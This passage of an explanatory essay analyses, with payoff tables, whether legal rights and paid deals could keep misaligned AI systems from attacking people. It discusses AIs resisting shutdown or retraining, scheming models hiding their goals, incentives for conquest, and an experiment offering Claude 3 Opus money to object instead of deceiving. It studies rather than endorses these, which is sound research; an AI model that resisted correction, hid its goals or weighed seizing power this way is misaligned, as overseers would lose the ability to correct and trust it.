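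In this example, a patient AI has more reason to attempt conquest than an impatient one, because conquest brings lasting gains after a single loss. In a repeated game, patience instead discourages cheating, because the losses that follow outlast the gain. Patience would discourage conquest too only if the person's future work were worth more to the AI than the person's resources.

### Legal rights as something to lose

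Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law could make peaceful trade more attractive than conflict. They consider AI systems that are *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue goals people do not want, and powerful enough that they might win a conflict with humanity but could not be sure of it. Under present law, such a system is its developer's property. The developer would want to shut it down or retrain it, so the system would have reason to resist.

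In one model, people and AIs each choose whether to attack, which means trying to disempower the other side permanently. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both do, each gets 1,000. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Threatening an AI with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to switch it off.

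A right not to be deleted may not be enough to secure peace between people and an AI. Salib and Goldstein model the right as a transfer that leaves an obedient AI with 1,500 and the people who exploit it with 3,500. The AI then obeys, because attacking would get it only 1,000. But if a lone attacker in the original game gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer produces the peaceful outcome. People would have to transfer more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. Every improvement in the AI's position also makes people worse off, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will honor the right.

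Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But courts could enforce many small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a medical discovery. Each bargain would make both sides richer, and an attack would end this trade. Fines could also deter an AI that had property to lose.

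A simple extension of their first game shows how much trade is necessary. In it, trade adds the same amount to each side's payoff if neither attacks, and nothing otherwise.

| Amount trade adds for each side | Each side's payoff from peace | Peace is the better choice if the chance that the other side attacks is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | no chance is low enough |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | no chance is low enough |
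| 3,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 12,000 | 15,000 | about 91% |

Peace can be an equilibrium only if trade adds more than 2,000. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium at every level of trade, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Large gains from trade make peace less fragile but don't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein also see a role for law as a focal point for both sides' expectations.

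They defend the size of these gains by appealing to comparative advantage. If AI labour becomes extremely valuable, AIs will want to leave less valuable work to people. That holds while AI labour is scarce, as in the example with a $20 ceiling. The argument would be weaker if AIs could be copied cheaply, or if they could gain more by seizing people's resources.

Another worry is that AIs would use their contracts and property to gather power. Salib and Goldstein answer that these rights also make peace more valuable to the AI, and that if they change its behaviour at all, the expected effect is good. This answer is weakest if wealth improves an AI's chance of winning a conflict faster than it increases what the AI would lose by starting one. People may also foresee this and repeal the rights while they still can. Salib and Goldstein raise the same objection to a right not to be deleted, which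 is that people would be tempted to strike a rising rival early. They reply that rights to trade are different because people benefit from them too, but those benefits would deter repeal only if they exceeded the danger people expected from a richer AI.

The argument deliberately excludes very weak and very powerful systems. People can reliably control today's systems, so self-interest gives them no reason to grant these systems rights. A system that could overpower humanity at no risk might need nothing from people, who would then be in the position of Hume's creatures. The proposal protects parties with moderate leverage, and any protection for the weaker party at either extreme must have another basis.

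### Deals with misaligned AI systems

Some researchers propose narrower bargains that would not require new rights. An AI secretly pursuing its own goals could admit it, or do honest work, in return for money or computing power. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical model in March 2028 that would like to seize power but recognizes that its abilities are limited. Such a model might prefer a modest payment to a risky attempt at seizing power, whereas one that could easily take over would have little reason to accept. The weaker model also has some leverage even under close control, because its developers cannot easily obtain evidence of its hidden goals.

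Distrust can eliminate the surplus that a deal requires. Suppose people would pay up to 100 for an AI's cooperation and the AI would accept 40, if each were sure that the other would keep its side of the deal. If each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other will, the AI will ask for at least 80 and people will pay at most 50. In general, if each side thinks the other will keep its side with probability p, a deal is possible only if the AI's minimum is no more than p² times the people's maximum. In this example, each would have to be at least 63% sure of the other.

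The people negotiating with an AI may also be unable to keep their promises. A company can pay an AI today, but it cannot commit future governments to respect the AI's property or set aside resources for it decades from now. An outside research group may not even be able to promise that the developer will keep the model running. There could also be little time to make a deal. If a system goes quickly from being fully controllable to being able to take over, people would have no need to pay it at first and no acceptable offer to make later.

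An AI's main difficulty is telling whether an offer is real. Developers control what a model sees, can train false beliefs into it, and often test models in invented situations. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment, so AIs will be wary. Even real money in a bank account may be worth little to an AI with no legal claim to it. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed that developers attach a credible "honest" tag to real offers and compensate AIs they have deceived in tests. Payments that an AI can spend immediately would also make it less dependent on promises.

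People, for their part, have to know what they are buying. This is easier for some purchases than for others.

| What people would buy | Whether they could check it | Which copies of the AI would have to keep the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the AI is misaligned | Often at once, for example by testing a hidden flaw it points out | One copy in one conversation may be enough |
| Honest work on a difficult research problem | Perhaps only months or years later | All the copies doing the work, for as long as it lasts |
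| A promise not to seize power | Hardly at all in advance | Nearly every copy that has an opportunity |

The last column matters because it is unclear who the other party is. An agreement made with a model in one conversation may not bind the same model in another, and further training may change the goals of a model that intended to keep it. Buying evidence avoids most of these problems. But Transformer notes that a reward for each proven plot could teach a model to plot and keep the evidence. Peter Salib adds that confessing may be a bad deal for the AI, since its developers will probably modify it or decline to deploy it.

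One experiment has tested whether payment works. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters, in some cases with an offer of up to $4,000 for causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The model may have been responding to the chance to be heard, in which case the result is weak evidence that money gives people leverage over a model.

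Pan argues that deals require only that an AI's behaviour respond to what people offer, whether or not it has any experiences. But if AI systems have interests that matter morally, some may want things that cost almost nothing, such as time to draw fractals. Decency might then require people to provide these unconditionally, so people could no longer offer them as payment.
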